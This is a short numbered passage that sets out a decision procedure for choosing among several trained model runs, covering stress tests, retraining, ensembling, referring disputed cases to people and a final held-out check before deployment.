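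### A sequence of decisions

1. Compute ambiguity, discrepancy and average self-consistency on data from the place of use. Compare the runs' stress-test scores after subtracting sampling noise.
2. If every run fails in the same way, change the training data or the task.
3. If only some runs fail, look for a constraint or new data that would rule out the failure. Retrain several models and check both their in-distribution accuracy and their spread on the stress tests.
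4. Discard runs that still break a requirement by more than noise could explain. If the remaining runs differ in fairness or simplicity, choose by a criterion fixed in advance.
5. Average the remaining runs if the decision doesn't need a single readable model.
6. Decide which cases go to a person, using a share of dissenting runs that the staff can handle. For cases that can't go to a person, decide in advance which mistake is worse.
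7. Test the finished system, including its rule for disputed cases, on a stress set that played no part in the earlier steps, and compare it with current practice.
8. If it fails there, don't deploy it, or limit it to the conditions in which it passed.
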